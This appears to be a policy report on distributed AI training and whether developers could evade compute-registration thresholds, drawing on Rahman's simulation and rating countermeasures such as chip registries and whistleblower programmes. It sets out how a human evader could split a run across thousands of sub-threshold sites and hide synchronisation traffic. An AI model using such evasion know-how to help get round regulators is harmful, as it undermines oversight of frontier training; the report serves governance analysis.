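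Developers also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, with 30 steps between exchanges. From every 4,096 changes, each participant sent only the 64 largest and saved the rest for a later round. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. The reduction was therefore

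(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

With 30 steps between exchanges, each participant sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training. Each update was about 2 gigabytes instead of 290, small enough for a 100-megabit-per-second connection to send in under three minutes.

Splitting a run across more sites still makes training less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and if that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, and the INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 machines for it.

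### The largest demonstrations

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many people contribute chips and nobody is in charge. They list GPT-4.5 among the models that developers have trained across several data centres. Training it took an estimated 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so a distributed run has probably already passed the threshold.

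Large companies can split a run across sites with little difficulty because they can afford fast links. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96% of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a network of 23 sites in the eastern United States with 10 gigawatts of power between them. The 4,800 kilometres of fibre and its equipment would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Each site would draw at least 300 MW, so an authority could easily find them all and would then only have to learn that they were training the same model.

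Training over the ordinary internet worries governments more, because the sites can be small. These runs are still far below the threshold.

| Model | Where it trained | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Internet, at least eight B200 chips per participant | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/210 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | 1/1,700 |
| Pluralis-8B | Internet, 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1/3,900 |
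| Orion-100B | 48 A100s in five data centres | 7 × 10^20 | 1/150,000 |

*Agora* (2026) describes the Pluralis-8B run, in which volunteers joined and left over 40 days. The run got 63% as much training per unit of compute as a cluster of H100s would have. The model that Cruz calls the largest of its kind in *Orion-100B* is the largest only by number of weights. To save money, the team stopped training it after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant's token total.

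In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year. If that growth continued from Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, they would reach 10^26 FLOP around the end of 2027. That pace will be hard to sustain, and the Pluralis run in July was much smaller than Covenant-72B. Epoch AI compares the possible supply of chips with earlier volunteer projects. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, while an AI network as expensive as Bitcoin's equipment could manage about 3 × 10^27. Epoch AI doesn't expect internet training to catch up with the leading companies this decade, but it could still reach a fixed threshold.

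*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports the most sceptical view, from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over the world's computers. The paper also warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade if distributed training keeps growing. That conclusion doesn't follow from the technique alone, because spreading a run out increases the number of chips that someone has to buy.

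### A run on thousands of tiny sites

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to find out how far a determined developer could get. MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would register every cluster faster than 16 H100s, the strictest limit in the literature. The simulated developer keeps every site below it, uses 100-megabit internet connections, and trains for up to 740 days. Two formulas give the result:

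local-equivalent compute = operations performed × distribution efficiency

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × data-balance factor

Efficiency is the product of several factors, each representing a loss. Infrequent exchanges reduce efficiency by 2 to 10%. Compression reduces it by about 1%, or more if several sites share one copy of the model and compress the data that passes between them. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies that have learned different things, which leaves 15 to 90% of the compute useful. The data-balance factor accounts for each site's small memory, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on far more data than is ideal.

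| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Chips per site | Efficiency | Quality-adjusted compute | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 16 H100s | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 16 GH200s | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 50 A100s | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 16 H100s | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

Rahman concludes that developers could evade MIRI's proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP, the EU's threshold and California's. This is convincing for the ban, but the quality-adjusted figures make evading the other two look pointless. A developer who spent $3.8 billion avoiding California's threshold would get a model about as good as one trained normally with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too little compute for a frontier model under SB 53. Similarly, the $31 million run would produce a model about as good as one trained normally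 with less compute than the EU's threshold. Rahman considers the quality adjustment too harsh for small models trained on moderately more data than is ideal, because they are cheaper to use afterwards, but the model in the last row is trained on 51 times the ideal amount.

Enough training data for such a run may not exist. At 39% efficiency, the chips have to perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations to achieve 10^26. Under the six-operations rule, a model with 180 billion weights would need about 235 trillion tokens to use that many operations, more than six times the 36 trillion in the European Commission's example. Rahman acknowledges that assuming enough data favours the evader, but estimates that the run would need only tens of trillions of tokens.

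The last row also takes about 75,000 H100s, most of which would apparently be waiting for data from the slow connections. Without these losses, about 2,000 H100s in one building could do 10^26 FLOP by running continuously for 740 days with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. A developer prepared to break the registration rule could therefore hide one 3 MW building much more cheaply than 4,706 small sites. The advantage of small sites is that each looks legal. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that an owner whose site is discovered can deny doing anything wrong.

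All these figures are extrapolations. The experiments behind the efficiency estimates used models of up to 16 billion weights and no more than 16 copies. The simulator extends the results to up to 250 times more copies. Rahman is confident that developers could pass the existing thresholds, but much less confident about precise values above 10^26 FLOP.

### Which countermeasures would work

Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else.

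| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
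| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

The low rating for traffic monitoring seems to contradict Seferis and Fist, who rely on traffic to find parallel jobs. In Rahman's simulation, a site needs less than 40 megabits a second, below the average American household's upload speed of 57. Internet providers can't read encrypted traffic. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and that a developer could lengthen or shift the interval to hide the pattern.

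A cloud company is better placed than an internet provider to detect a split run because it knows which customer is sending the data and how many AI chips that customer has. Even so, the limit on data sent has to be very low, and Seferis and Fist would set it a few orders of magnitude below what ordinary training sends. Covenant's participants sent about 4,400 times less than ordinary training would, so a limit 1,000 times lower would have missed them and one 10,000 times lower would have caught them. For a model of that size, the lower limit is about 3 terabytes over the whole run, which many honest customers exceed.

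Tracking chips looks much more promising, because distributed training needs more of them. An evader who needs 75,000 H100s is easier to notice in sales records than one who needs 2,000. Location checks would help find the scattered sites, but many existing chips can't support them. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has trained models on a mix of chip generations without losing performance, so an evader could also use old chips that no registry lists.

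Whistleblowers become more likely as the number of sites grows. At the failure rate that Meta reported for Llama 3, 75,000 H100s would have about 36 faults a day, spread over 4,706 addresses. Software could work around many of them, but technicians would still be travelling constantly between sites with no obvious purpose. If 500 people knew about the scheme and each had a 0.1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 39% chance of at least one report. Rahman suggests a programme to reward people who report unauthorised training, like that of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. The Senate has passed a bill that would create a similar programme for illegal chip exports.

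A short-notice inspection of one site might find records that lead to the others, but inspectors would need to visit many of them at once. In Douillard's tests, training continued after whole groups of chips dropped out, so closing sites one at a time could let the developer continue at the others.

### Registering clusters by memory as well as speed

MIRI's original registration limit was based only on speed, so a site could stay under it by using older chips with a lot of memory. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280, so each site can hold a model about three times as large. MIRI therefore added a memory limit, and a cluster now needs registration if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory.

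MIRI wrote in April that this change would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, a month later, gives a smaller increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The change makes no difference to the simulated run of 10^26 FLOP, because its sites have 16 H100s each and are exactly at the memory limit.

A hospital, university laboratory or small company might have to register a single new server. Rahman expects ordinary users to notice very little, since research workstations, rendering farms and servers with eight H100s all stay below both limits, but this holds only for older equipment. Rahman's figures for NVIDIA's GB200 system give each chip 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second and 192 gigabytes of memory, so eight such chips exceed both limits. Four Vera Rubin chips would exceed the speed limit. More of these owners would have to register with each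 generation of chips unless governments raised the limits.

How much of a burden this would be for them depends on what registration involves. Filling in a form with the owner, the address and the number of chips would take an hour. The cost of that time is trivial compared with the price of the hardware, which by Rahman's estimates is about $800,000 for 16 installed H100s. But under MIRI's agreement, governments would also monitor what registered clusters do. A laboratory with patients' records or unpublished research on its server would have to let inspectors in or install monitoring equipment, and it might need a member of staff to handle the monitoring.

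Scher and Thiergart think governments may have to monitor even relatively small data centres if the suspected evader is a state, because it could combine groups of perhaps 5,000 chips for one large run. A national authority that only wants to know about runs above 10^26 FLOP could set its registration limit much higher than MIRI's. If the limit were 1,000 H100s, a developer would need at least 29 unregistered sites for the standard 100-day run, even if splitting the run caused no loss of efficiency, and each site would draw about 1.5 MW. Nearly all university departments and small companies would be exempt.
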